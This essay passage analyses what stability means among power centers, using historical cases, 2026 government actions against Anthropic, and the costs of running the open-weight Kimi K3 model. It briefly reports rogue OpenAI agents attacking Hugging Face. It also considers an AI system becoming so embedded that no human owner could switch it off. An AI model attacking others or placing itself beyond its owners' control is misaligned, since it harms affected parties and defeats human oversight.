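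The objection is that nothing constrains the guarantor. Forethought cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. An authority strong enough to protect every minority could also destroy any of them. A guarantor's good record offers limited reassurance, because Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that even a democracy could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need people.

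The better arrangement depends partly on whether one cares about the average result or the worst one. Suppose each of twelve independent societies has a 30 percent chance of turning intolerant within a century, and a guarantor has only a 5 percent chance. On average, 70 percent of the independent societies will stay tolerant, and the chance that all twelve turn is about one in two million. With the guarantor, an average of 95 percent will stay tolerant, but there is a 5 percent chance that every society loses its freedom at once, perhaps for good. As with the twenty AIs earlier, much of the advantage of having many societies disappears if they share a flaw, for instance because they all take advice from similar models.

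Forethought suggests dividing power inside whatever body takes the lead, for example among several companies in one country or among several democracies. It also recommends that new global institutions expire unless their members renew them. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, similarly began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and put those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network.

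An expiry date works only if somebody can make the guarantor respect it. Intelsat's members could have left, but nobody can leave a world government with an obedient army. An incorruptible AI could enforce the limits instead, but then any mistake in those limits would become permanent too. A guarantor flexible enough to correct its errors is thus also flexible enough to abuse its power. Outside rivals would ease this dilemma, but they would also bring back the competition the guarantor was meant to control.

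### How to measure plurality

Counting the ways of life that have adherents misses how much influence each one has. Suppose ten traditions each have a tenth of the population. The formula used earlier for powers gives an effective number of 10. If one tradition makes 91 percent of the decisions about schools, courts and budgets, and the others make 1 percent each, the effective number by influence is only 1.2. Old traditions then survive as dress and food, and the gap between the two numbers measures how much of the variety has little effect on such decisions.

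Variety in what models write is a poor substitute for either number. Davey and colleagues found that some very small models seemed highly diverse in Japanese and Basque, but their answers turned out to be gibberish. Schaeffer and colleagues more than tripled one measure of variety by telling models to write like a startling poet, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be chance. When Parikh asked for the name of a country, two thirds of the American students named their own, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada. The students' answers were better evidence of who they were, even though they varied less.

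Conversely, two advisers may use the same polite phrases but give a young farmer opposite advice about an aging parent. A better test would therefore give models a real choice between values, record what they recommend, and check whether the recommendation changes when the person asking belongs to a different community. A single model that passed could serve more ways of life than a hundred models that failed in the same way. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sets up part of this test. It asks four leading models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compares their answers with those of people in thirteen countries, with and without instructions to answer for a given country.

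Any result also depends on the comparison. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that signs of excessive agreement between models can almost disappear when an analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Agreement between two models that murder is wrong isn't evidence of lost variety. For plurality, the natural comparison is with people, and with the same communities over time. Surveys could track whether people within a community still disagree, whether communities still differ, whether members can leave, and whether anyone is founding new communities.

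That comparison is getting harder to make. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of their prompts from paid volunteers online, but they suspected that AI had written most of the answers and didn't use the data.

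## How the three kinds of stability come apart

If any one kind of stability ensured the other two, the minister could satisfy Ines, Tom and Noor by aiming for that one. The table applies all three readings to six historical cases and to the world of George Orwell's *1984*.

| Case | Persistence | Peace | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1495–1815 | Yes, for the great powers | No | Between countries, much less within them |
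| China, 656–221 BC | For about four centuries, then no | No | Yes, until unification |
| Partitions of Poland, 1772–1795 | For the partitioners, not for Poland | Among the partitioners | Poland lost its institutions and kept its language and faith |
| Europe, 1815–1914 | Yes | Mostly | Limited by repression |
| Cold War, 1945–1991 | Two superpowers, until one collapsed | Between the two, not elsewhere | Two rival systems, little open dissent in one of them |
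| Ottoman Empire | No, one ruler | Inside the empire, apart from revolts | Yes, on unequal terms |
| The novel's three superstates | Yes | No | No |

Each kind of stability can fail while another holds. Europe's great powers survived without peace, and the powers that partitioned Poland stayed at peace with each other while they divided it. Ancient China had many schools of thought during constant war. The Ottomans ruled many faiths, but none of them was independent. The rulers of nineteenth-century Europe kept a long peace partly by crushing dissent. The only example of persistence with no plurality at all comes from the novel, so the evidence that persistence can exist without plurality is the weakest.

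### Why Europe kept its rivals and China did not

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Hui asks why two systems of warring states ended so differently. For more than three centuries the Chinese system behaved as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each rose toward dominance and then fell back because other states allied against it, it overreached, or it broke up internally.

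In 356 BC Qin, then one of the weaker powers, began to reform. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, introduced universal conscription, and replaced nobles with appointed officials who administered individual households. Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power before the reforms, and it started 51 of the 95 after them. Its targets formed only eight alliances in response to those 51 wars, and they attacked one another in another 27.

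By 257 BC Qin held about half of the system's territory, roughly the share at which a leader in the static coalition model no longer needs partners. An alliance under a single general from Wei still defeated it ten years later. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

European rulers had nothing like Qin's administration. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed against future taxes, and sold public offices. They could beat weaker neighbors but could rarely hold the territory they took or profit from it, so wars tended to end close to where they had begun. Hui describes this as a balance of weaknesses more than of strengths. If that is right, Europe is poorer evidence for persistence than it seems, because the great powers survived partly through one another's incompetence.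 Napoleon, who had conscripts and a working tax system, came close to ending that balance. A government with AI officials and soldiers might run a conquered country better than Qin did.

Unification also reduced intellectual variety in China. Before it, a philosopher whom one king ignored could try a rival court. According to the traditional history, eight years after unification the First Emperor, on the advice of his minister Li Si, ordered the burning of most privately held works of philosophy and history. Historians doubt that the burning was thorough, but a scholar who objected no longer had another court to go to.

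### A peace that Poland paid for

Eighteenth-century Poland was large but weak. Its nobles elected the king, and any single member of parliament could block a bill. Schvéd (2021) explains in *The First Partition of Poland and the Issue of the European Balance* that most Polish nobles thought this weakness kept them safe. They believed that a weak buffer state suited all its neighbors, and that if one of them attacked, another power would surely help. French and British diplomats thought much the same for decades.

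The nobles were right that their neighbors were rivals but wrong to assume that rivals could not make a deal. According to Infoplease's *Poland, partitions of*, Frederick II of Prussia proposed the first partition because he feared a war between Austria and Russia over Ottoman lands on the Danube. Under his plan, Russia would give up those lands and take part of Poland instead, and Prussia and Austria would take matching shares.

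Suppose three neighbors hold 100 units each and the country between them holds 30. If one neighbor takes all 30, it has 130 and the other two have reason to fight it. If each takes 10, all three have 110 and none has gained on the others. When Poland's three neighbors divided it, France and Britain disapproved but did nothing. The three could divide Poland without losing anything they needed because it was inessential in the sense of the coalition model.

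Schvéd stresses that the partitioners reached these agreements without going to war with one another. The partitions were less peaceful for Poles. Russian and Prussian troops marched into Poland before the second partition and crushed an uprising before the third. Formal definitions also disagree about whether the system was stable. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty, and Europe plainly did not meet that definition. But under Deutsch and Singer's definition, a system can lose a few members and still be stable.

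### Several faiths under one ruler

In *Burying the Millet System*, Ueno (2025) argues that the Ottoman Empire never had the fixed system that political scientists have long cited as proof that one ruler can preserve many ways of life. On the classic account, the sultans sorted their Christian and Jewish subjects into three self-governing communities, or millets, and left each to its religious head for more than four centuries. In Ueno's account, the government mainly wanted revenue from the churches until the late seventeenth century. It then strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul to stop Catholic missionaries from converting its subjects. From the middle of the nineteenth century, it saw the clergy as a possible pretext for foreign intervention and tried to control them.

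Christians and Jews also took disputes to the state's courts, which applied Islamic rules, so they did not live entirely under their own law. Their communities still survived for centuries. *The Ottoman Millet System* attributes this to a general policy of toleration and to constant bargaining between the government and religious leaders.

Toleration that depends on a government's needs can end when those needs change. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno, 2025) describes how Ottoman officials grew suspicious of non-Muslims in general and tightened security in the capital after the Greeks revolted in the 1820s. In 1915 the government began to deport and kill its Armenian subjects, of whom perhaps a million died. Relying on a single guarantor carries this danger, which Tom's measure would not capture because a state that massacres its own people is not fighting another power center.

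### What one kind of stability can cost another

Keeping many power centers can require a war, as Ines already accepts. The theorist Hedley Bull thought that a balance of power exists chiefly to preserve the system of states and that it sometimes requires war, according to reading notes on the Saass22 Wiki. But a war against one would-be dominator can help another. In China in 284 BC, an alliance crushed Qi, then the strongest obstacle to Qin, after Qin had helped turn the other states against it. Qi's defeat cleared the way for Qin to dominate. A coalition that fights to preserve the balance therefore needs to know who will be strongest after the war.

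Tom faces the opposite problem. Han and Wei grew so demoralized that they gave Qin territory without fighting, and each gift made the next demand harder to refuse. Qin absorbed both states, but its empire's taxes and forced labor provoked rebellions, and the dynasty fell fifteen years after unification.

Weaker states can sometimes accept a dominant power without being conquered later. Schroeder argues in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* that peace lasted after Napoleon even though Britain and Russia were far stronger and safer than Austria, Prussia and France. The three weaker powers tolerated this because the two stronger ones seldom used their full strength and left them smaller spheres of influence. Such dominance is easier to accept from two leaders who can check each other than from one.

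The difficulty for Noor is that free competition tends to make rivals alike. Hui quotes Waltz on this point, and the Warring States are an example. They copied one another's programs for a rich country and a strong army for generations before Qin applied them most thoroughly. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* describes a similar pattern, in which mass infantry replaced small aristocratic forces, governments centralized and the number of states fell. A state that kept its old nobility and small army could expect to be conquered. Poland kept its parliamentary veto, and its parliament did not complete a single session between 1736 and 1763.

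Limits on competition can relieve this pressure. After 1815, Schroeder writes, the great powers competed for influence and no longer tried to eliminate one another, so a country could fall behind without disappearing. But somebody has to enforce such limits and decide what they protect. The great powers enforced the post-1815 limits, and by the 1820s Austria, Prussia and Russia were using them to protect monarchs from their subjects.

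### When the three do travel together

All these cases could still be exceptions. On this view, independent powers tend to keep the peace because rivals restrain each other, and people who live differently need an independent power to protect them. Little (2014) says in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society* that Bull made the balance of power the foundation for the other institutions of international order. Those institutions include diplomacy and international law, which mean little to a state that can dictate terms to everyone. Bull also thought that local balances had saved weak states from absorption by strong neighbors.

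Belgium is a good example. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the great powers met in London and eventually guaranteed the new country's independence. The guarantee brought peace to a region where armies had fought for centuries, and it lasted until 1914. The Belgians kept their own constitution, and no great power had to fight to protect its own.

Belgium and Poland both lay between rival great powers, but only Belgium survived, because the powers could agree on how to divide Poland and could not agree on Belgium. Poland's three neighbors could each take a share without any of them gaining on the others. A French diplomat suggested dividing Belgium, but Britain would not let another great power hold the Belgian coast. Rivalry protects a weak state when every possible division would leave some strong power worse off than leaving that state alone.

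Protectors can also do harm. In 1764 Prussia and Russia jointly guaranteed the veto, a distinctive feature of Poland's constitution, because it kept the country helpless. The possibility of foreign intervention on behalf of Christians gave the Ottoman government a reason to distrust them. A minority is better off with a protector that gains from the minority's strength and is close enough to help before the minority's rulers can retaliate.

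The Cold War supports the argument only in the case of the two superpowers. They avoided war with each other, and each sustained a different social system, but wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions. As an essay on E-International Relations points out, when the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace", he meant the stability of the system, not an absence of violence. So his "peace" was partly what Ines means by stability.

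Rivalry also stops restraining rulers if none of them can lose. In Orwell's novel, a dissident author explains that rulers once had to respect facts in at least one area, because a country that used false arithmetic to design its guns would lose its independence. The three superstates are too strong to conquer, so their rulers can believe whatever they like. The superstates fight endlessly, have nearly identical societies, and need the war to keep their own people obedient. If AI made real rulers just as safe from one another, they could do the same, and their subjects would lose whatever protection the rulers' fear of defeat had given them.

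### Stable and bad

Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) described how such a world might come about, four years before the novel appeared. He expected the bomb to remain so expensive that only a few countries could build it. They would tacitly agree not to use it on one another and would rule everyone else, who would have no chance of revolt. He feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity." He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might instead have ended the police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

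Stability makes an order last, which is good only if the order is good. If an order has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it lasts 50 years on average. Halving that chance raises the average to 100 years, whether people flourish under the order or are enslaved by it.

Stability can be bad under all three readings. The novel's superstates are an example of bad persistence. Peace among the great powers survived while Austria crushed revolts in Naples and Piedmont, France one in Spain, and Russia one in Poland. An empire that preserves plurality by letting each faith govern its members may also let those faiths punish members who doubt or leave.

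Whether people should welcome the collapse of a bad order also depends on how it ends. The dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991 was a major loss of persistence, because one of only two superpowers was gone. But Tom could be relieved that the two had not fought, and Noor could point to churches that reopened and nations that again ran their own schools. If the same regime had ended in a nuclear war, few people would have survived to benefit.

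### How the dates change the verdict

Europe's record from 1495 to 1815 covers 320 years. At the same age, in 336 BC, the Chinese system also had several great powers, and Qin was still weaker than Qi. An observer comparing the two systems at that age would have found no sign that one would end in a universal empire. The Chinese system ended at 435 years, an age Europe reached in 1930. Europe's great powers were still independent then, but fifteen years later two superpowers divided the continent between them.

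The record of the century after 1815 changes just as sharply if one adds a few years. By the summer of 1914, Europe had gone 99 years without a general war, and every great power of 1815 was still a great power. By the end of 1918, Europe had fought a war greater than any before it, and Austria-Hungary no longer existed. Schroeder thinks the early success contributed to the later failure, because governments became good at managing crises and used the settlement to block the reforms that might have prevented those crises.

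A judgment about stability can also become more favorable over a longer period. An observer in 1800 would have said that Poland had failed to persist. It disappeared as a state for 120 years, as Lukowski notes, then returned because enough people still spoke Polish and thought of themselves as Poles. Plurality survived the loss of independence and helped to restore it. A conqueror able to shape what every child learns might prevent such a return.

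The choice of dates matters most when a system is near its end. All six of Qin's main rivals still existed in 231 BC and none did ten years later, so counting states would have given almost no warning. But Han and Wei had lost their standing as great powers in 293 BC, and by the 230s each had shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture. Although Qin's rivals kept their own kings and courts until Qin decided to conquer them, Li Si told the king of Qin that they already obeyed as if they were part of Qin.

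## Which actors count as independent power centers

A count of power centers can mislead today, as it did in the last years before Qin conquered its rivals. Ines and Tom forecast that a dozen actors will hold AI that nobody else can switch off. They include companies in that dozen, but a company can look independent for years until its government gives it an order. Counting power centers therefore requires knowing what each actor could do if a stronger one turned against it.

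### Three tests of independence

For an actor that relies on AI, not needing another's permission to act or survive comes down to three tests:

1. It controls the means, so nobody else can switch off its AI or decide what the AI may do.
2. It can resist coercion, so it can refuse a stronger actor's demand and still exist afterward.
3. It can carry on if others withdraw supply, such as chips, electricity or new models.

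An actor can do well on one test and badly on another. In 2022 Ukraine's army held off Russia, but it communicated through Starlink, a satellite internet service controlled by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) describes how Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

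Monteiro counts a state as a major power if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, which is a much stricter version of the second test. By this standard, Japan is a minor power, as is Niue, a Pacific island whose economy is about a millionth the size of Japan's. The standard is useful for identifying who could survive the worst case, which matters if one expects the leading power to try to eliminate its rivals. It is too strict for ordinary politics, where Japan regularly refuses other countries' demands. A milder test is whether an actor can refuse something important and still run its own affairs a year later.

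The supply test needs softening too, because hardly any actor would fully pass it. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saying that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, which left even the United States in difficulty. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish between a country that is *sensitive* to a cutoff, meaning it suffers at once, and one that is *vulnerable*, meaning it still suffers after it has had time to adapt. A country that loses its chip supplier and finds another in three months is only sensitive. Vulnerability is the greater threat to independence, especially when the supplier can do without the customer.

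### Why Waltz bet on states

Waltz recognized that companies could be rich and influential, but he argued in *Theory of International Politics* that states set the rules under which companies operate and rewrite them when enough is at stake. He also bet that the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and perhaps even Uganda were more likely to be around in a century than Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson.

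Almost halfway through that century, each list has lost one name. The Soviet Union has dissolved, and Massey-Ferguson is now another company's brand. Waltz's bet is no better than even so far, but his argument about rules doesn't depend on it. A company needs a state to enforce its contracts and protect its buildings, and a state can seize company property within its territory.

States are less likely to pass the test of control when the means they must control are advanced AI. Most countries have no leading developer, and their governments rent models from foreign companies. Such a government may have an army and a seat at the United Nations, but its tax office could stop working if the company supplying its models closed the account.

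### The case for technology companies

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar". He explains in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that he thought a handful of technology companies had gained enough power over economies, societies and even national security to behave like sovereigns. They wrote the rules of digital space, where governments found it hard to reach them.

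AI strengthens his case, because few organizations have the computing power, data and engineers to build advanced models. Outsiders also know less than the developers about what those models can do. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) describes this as infrastructural power, which companies gain by controlling the technical foundations others rely on. It attributes the breakup of the global digital order to states' attempts to confront that power with export controls, bans and partnerships of their own.

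By 2025 Bremmer expected a technopolar United States to face a China whose government had reasserted control of its technology companies after cracking down on Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2020. He no longer expected a clear victory for either side. He also thought some American technologists had gone from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress, and then received sweeping influence over federal agencies. But that influence depended on the president, and Bremmer thought the partnership might fray.

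### Two confrontations with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government twice used its power against Anthropic, one of the companies that might appear on a technopolar list. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the first dispute. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

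Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. In August the court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. A month later, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different rule (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

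Anthropic lost a major customer but was still in business and still had its two restrictions seven months later, so it has done well so far on the milder test of resistance. It had help from a judge, who is part of the same state that was punishing it. A company in a country without independent courts would have had to resist without that help.

The court also found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce its restrictions, which existed only in contracts. Musk could refuse Ukraine because his company operated the satellites, but Anthropic could not shut off Claude once the military was using it on protected systems.

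The second confrontation was over in hours. On the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it switched off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The government had never used export controls this way, and lawyers doubted whether it could. Anthropic also objected, but complied while doing so. By the end of June, the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

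The two cases suggest that a company can refuse a government request more easily than it can carry on after its government tells it to stop. Even the power to refuse is uncertain, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel the company. Two cases with one company can't show how Google or OpenAI would fare, but they point to a gap in the technopolar argument. Bremmer's most striking example is an American company that overruled Ukraine. A company may well be a power center in its dealings with a foreign government even if its own government can close it down in an evening.

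Ines and Tom's forecast therefore requires a lot of the companies in it. In June 2026, someone other than Anthropic could switch off Anthropic's newest models.

### Can an AI system be a power center itself?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power among four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises, and some AI systems. It counts an entity as an actor if others have to organize their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. A fraud detection system that leads a bank to freeze someone's account can qualify, whether or not it has a mind.

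Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also distinguish five kinds of power, which come from money, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, accepted authority, and physical force. Each kind of actor has its own mix. Governments have armies and courts, companies have capital and data, and people can vote, strike and protest. This is a reason to care about variety among power centers as well as their number, since ten companies can compete on price but none can hold an election or free someone from prison. They therefore want institutions that let the four kinds of actor check one another.

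But an actor in Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' sense need not be a power center, as two of their own examples show. Amazon scrapped a hiring tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The British government abandoned an algorithm that had assigned exam grades in 2020, after a public outcry. Both systems shaped people's lives in ways they could not avoid, but both ended when their owners chose to end them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that AI's legitimacy comes from the people and institutions that use it.

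One could argue that some AI systems become so embedded that switching them off would do enormous damage. That would give a system some protection, just as the losses an invader would expect help protect a country. To pass all three tests, though, the system would also need hardware, electricity and repairs that no human owner could take away.

### Using, running, modifying and producing AI

"Having AI" can mean four different things, and they give very different amounts of independence.

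| Ability | What it requires | Who can take it away | Do open weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model | An account with a provider | The provider, or a government that gives it orders | Indirectly, by allowing more providers |
| Running it | The weights, chips and electricity | Whoever can seize the hardware or cut the power | Yes, to anyone with the hardware |
| Modifying it | The same, plus examples and skill | The same | Yes, though some changes need far more hardware |
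| Producing the next generation | Very many chips, data, methods and researchers | Chip suppliers and governments | No, though a finished model can help |

In June, Anthropic's foreign customers had access to Fable 5 but no copies of it, so they lost access within hours. A letter to the developer would not have switched off a published model running on their own machines. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked leading closed models for help when rogue OpenAI agents attacked it. The closed models refused because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face defended itself with the open model GLM.

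People who can't run a model themselves also benefit when its weights are public, because several companies can offer it. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, so a customer turned away by one could try another. But under the license, a company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot AI, once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot AI can sue a large hosting company, though it can't easily stop someone from running K3 in private.

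Having K3's weights isn't enough to produce the next model. NVIDIA (2026) lists K3's training data and collection methods as undisclosed, so someone with the weights doesn't fully know how K3 was made. They can train a useful smaller model on K3's answers, but they would still need computing power and research to go beyond K3.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That would fill the memory of about ten data-center chips with 141 gigabytes each, or about 58 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

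The published files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The format, MXFP4, stores each number in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest is probably parts of the model that Moonshot AI stored more precisely. The weights alone therefore need 12 of the data-center chips or 66 of the consumer cards. There is no fuller version that Moonshot AI compressed for release, because K3 trained with 4-bit weights from an early stage of its fine-tuning, as users point out in Hugging Face's *BF16 when?*.

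A working system needs extra memory for the conversations it is handling. A user who posted measurements on Moonshot AI's page for the model ran it on 16 of the 141-gigabyte chips, in two linked machines. It wrote about 17 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second for a single request, and about 147 a second in total for 54 requests at once. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), but that advice is for a fast commercial service.

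Even for someone who could afford the consumer cards, they would be hard to power at home. If each draws 450 watts at full load, 66 of them need about 30 kilowatts, more than the 23 that a British house with a 100-amp supply can take. Someone willing to wait could instead keep the weights on a fast storage drive. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or roughly 58 gigabytes. Reading them at 7 gigabytes a second takes about eight seconds, so a 500-token answer would take over an hour.

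Modifying K3 can take little more hardware than running it if an actor trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Retraining every parameter with a common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3, which would fill about 320 of the data-center chips. By comparison, running K3 takes a dozen chips, and Barnett estimates that training a leading model from scratch takes 10,000 or more.

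### Communities and individuals

The political scientist James C. Scott makes the best historical case for counting communities as independent power centers in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). He argues that many peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia stayed out of reach of the lowland states for about two thousand years. They lived on steep ground, moved often and grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily count or carry away. This made conquering them more trouble than it was worth, so they didn't need to defeat an army. But Scott thinks this largely ended after 1945, when roads, telephones and aircraft made the hills easier to reach. AI that can search satellite images and intercepted messages would make hiding even harder.

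A community with its own AI would have a different kind of independence. At 147 tokens a second, the 16-chip system could write 12.7 million tokens a day. If each person needed 20,000 tokens a day, including those the model uses for reasoning, it could serve about 630 people, provided their requests were spread evenly through the day. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $480,000, or about $760 a person. A village, a religious order or a trade union could plausibly pay that. No foreign company could then cut off its AI tutor or legal adviser, though its own government could still seize the machines.

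James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg make the boldest case for counting individuals as independent power centers. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), they predicted that encryption would let people keep wealth where no government could seize it, and that states would have to compete for citizens as shops compete for customers. Part of this has come true, since a person can now hold digital money under a password that nobody else knows. But that person still lives in some state's territory, where the police can arrest them. A person with a downloaded model can refuse a company's terms, which is useful but far short of being able to survive without a state's permission.

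An individual can also run a much smaller model on a laptop. They control it fully, but it is less capable, so people will have to choose between a model they own and a better one that someone else can withdraw. This does not settle how much a personal AI could still strengthen individuals.

### How long the independence lasts

A downloaded model will work as well in ten years as it does today, but the hardware will eventually fail. Suppose a community's 16 chips fail at a rate of 10 percent a year and it can't buy replacements. On average about 13 still work after two years and fewer than 12 after three, so K3 no longer fits. A community that fears a cutoff should buy spares while it can. Electricity is easier to replace. A diesel generator can power two machines, though not a data center that trains new models.

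The model also falls behind newer ones. If developers published no more weights for two years, the present lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities would grow to 28 to 31 months for people who relied on published weights, unless they could make the improvements themselves. That might not matter for translating letters, but it could be disastrous for someone who needs the model to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

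Developers may well stop publishing model weights. Alderson warns in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that training is expensive and the companies that give away weights are not charities. Meta did not release the weights of its Muse Spark model, and Alibaba has offered more of its models first or only through paid access. But about half of the 96 models RedMonk tracks are open in some form. Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all.

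On the supply test, open weights give their holders a model they can keep using, but not a continuing supply of new ones. Holders can therefore survive the loss of a supplier for some time, and for longer if they have spare chips and face no rival with a newer model.

### Power centers inside power centers

Most actors that might count as independent power centers belong to or depend on larger ones. A person belongs to a community, which may depend on a company, which answers to a state. Making actors at one level more independent can therefore require a more powerful actor at another. In 1911, for example, the United States broke up Standard Oil into 34 companies. If the government had been too weak to enforce the breakup, one company would have continued to dominate the country's oil industry.

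A government strong enough to split up an AI company to protect competition can also ruin one for its opinions. James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself. To solve this problem, he proposed dividing power inside the state. Anthropic benefited from that division when one court ruled for it, but the appeals court's ruling shows that such protection is incomplete. A state also can't check its largest companies if their owners have captured it, which is why Bremmer worries about states and companies fusing.

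Merging companies within a region can give the world another independent power center. Suppose training a leading model takes 100,000 chips and five European companies have 25,000 each. None of them can train one alone, but if they merge, the combined company has 125,000 chips and can. Europeans would then depend less on the United States and China, but they would no longer have five domestic companies to choose from.

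Because of nesting, the count also varies with the situation. Suppose twelve companies build leading AI, six in each of two countries. In ordinary years they compete, hire one another's staff and sometimes defy their governments, so there may be twelve centers of decision. In a war, each government would probably take control of its six, and the number of pairs that could fight would fall from 66 to one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues likewise expect crises to return physical power to states. Tom, who cares about major war, should count the two governments. Ines can count the twelve companies only if they could survive a government that wanted to stop them.

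## Open weights when the power centers are states or firms

People who see companies as power centers tend to view open weights differently from people who see states that way, as the dispute of July 2026 showed. Less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the US Treasury secretary and the president's science adviser floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to RedMonk. Microsoft's jointly signed letter of July 24 opposed restrictions mainly for the sake of companies and their customers. In Anthropic's July 27 reply, Dario Amodei also rejected a ban, but he worried most about dangers from states.

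### Two objections to the same ban

The signatories argue that a startup or a university can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. A customer with its own copy keeps control of its data and of whatever it has taught the model, so no single provider can lock it in. If a few companies supplied all advanced AI as closed models, each would be a single point of failure. The signatories therefore want policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared training data, and avoid early restrictions that would push developers overseas. Most of this argument concerns persistence among firms.

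Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for very deep repression at home. Permanent military superiority would threaten persistence among states, and repression that deep would end plurality inside one of them. He thinks this fear doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights. The most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

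Both arguments could be right. Suppose five hundred companies run their own copies of published models, while the Chinese army alone has a model two years ahead of those. The companies would have the independence the signatories want for them, but Amodei's worst fear would also have come true.

Other parts of the dispute are about facts. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Tests could in principle settle both points, which matter most for what small groups might do with a model. Amodei also thinks that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips, so chip controls would address his main fear directly. The signatories don't discuss this premise, because a chip shortage in China isn't a problem for institutions such as American hospitals.

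Some people attribute the whole dispute to self-interest. Axios reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its closed-model business. Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, did not sign the letter at first but later did. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) sees interests on every side. The chipmaker NVIDIA gains when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and academics like Artzi need open models for their research. These motives are a good reason to check each claim, but they don't make a chipmaker wrong about competition or a closed developer wrong about China.

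### How far behind open models are, and who makes them

Both arguments depend on how good published models are. If they were years behind the best models, they would give companies little independence and states little to fear or gain.

| Published | What evaluators compared | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
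| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, via Semafor |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
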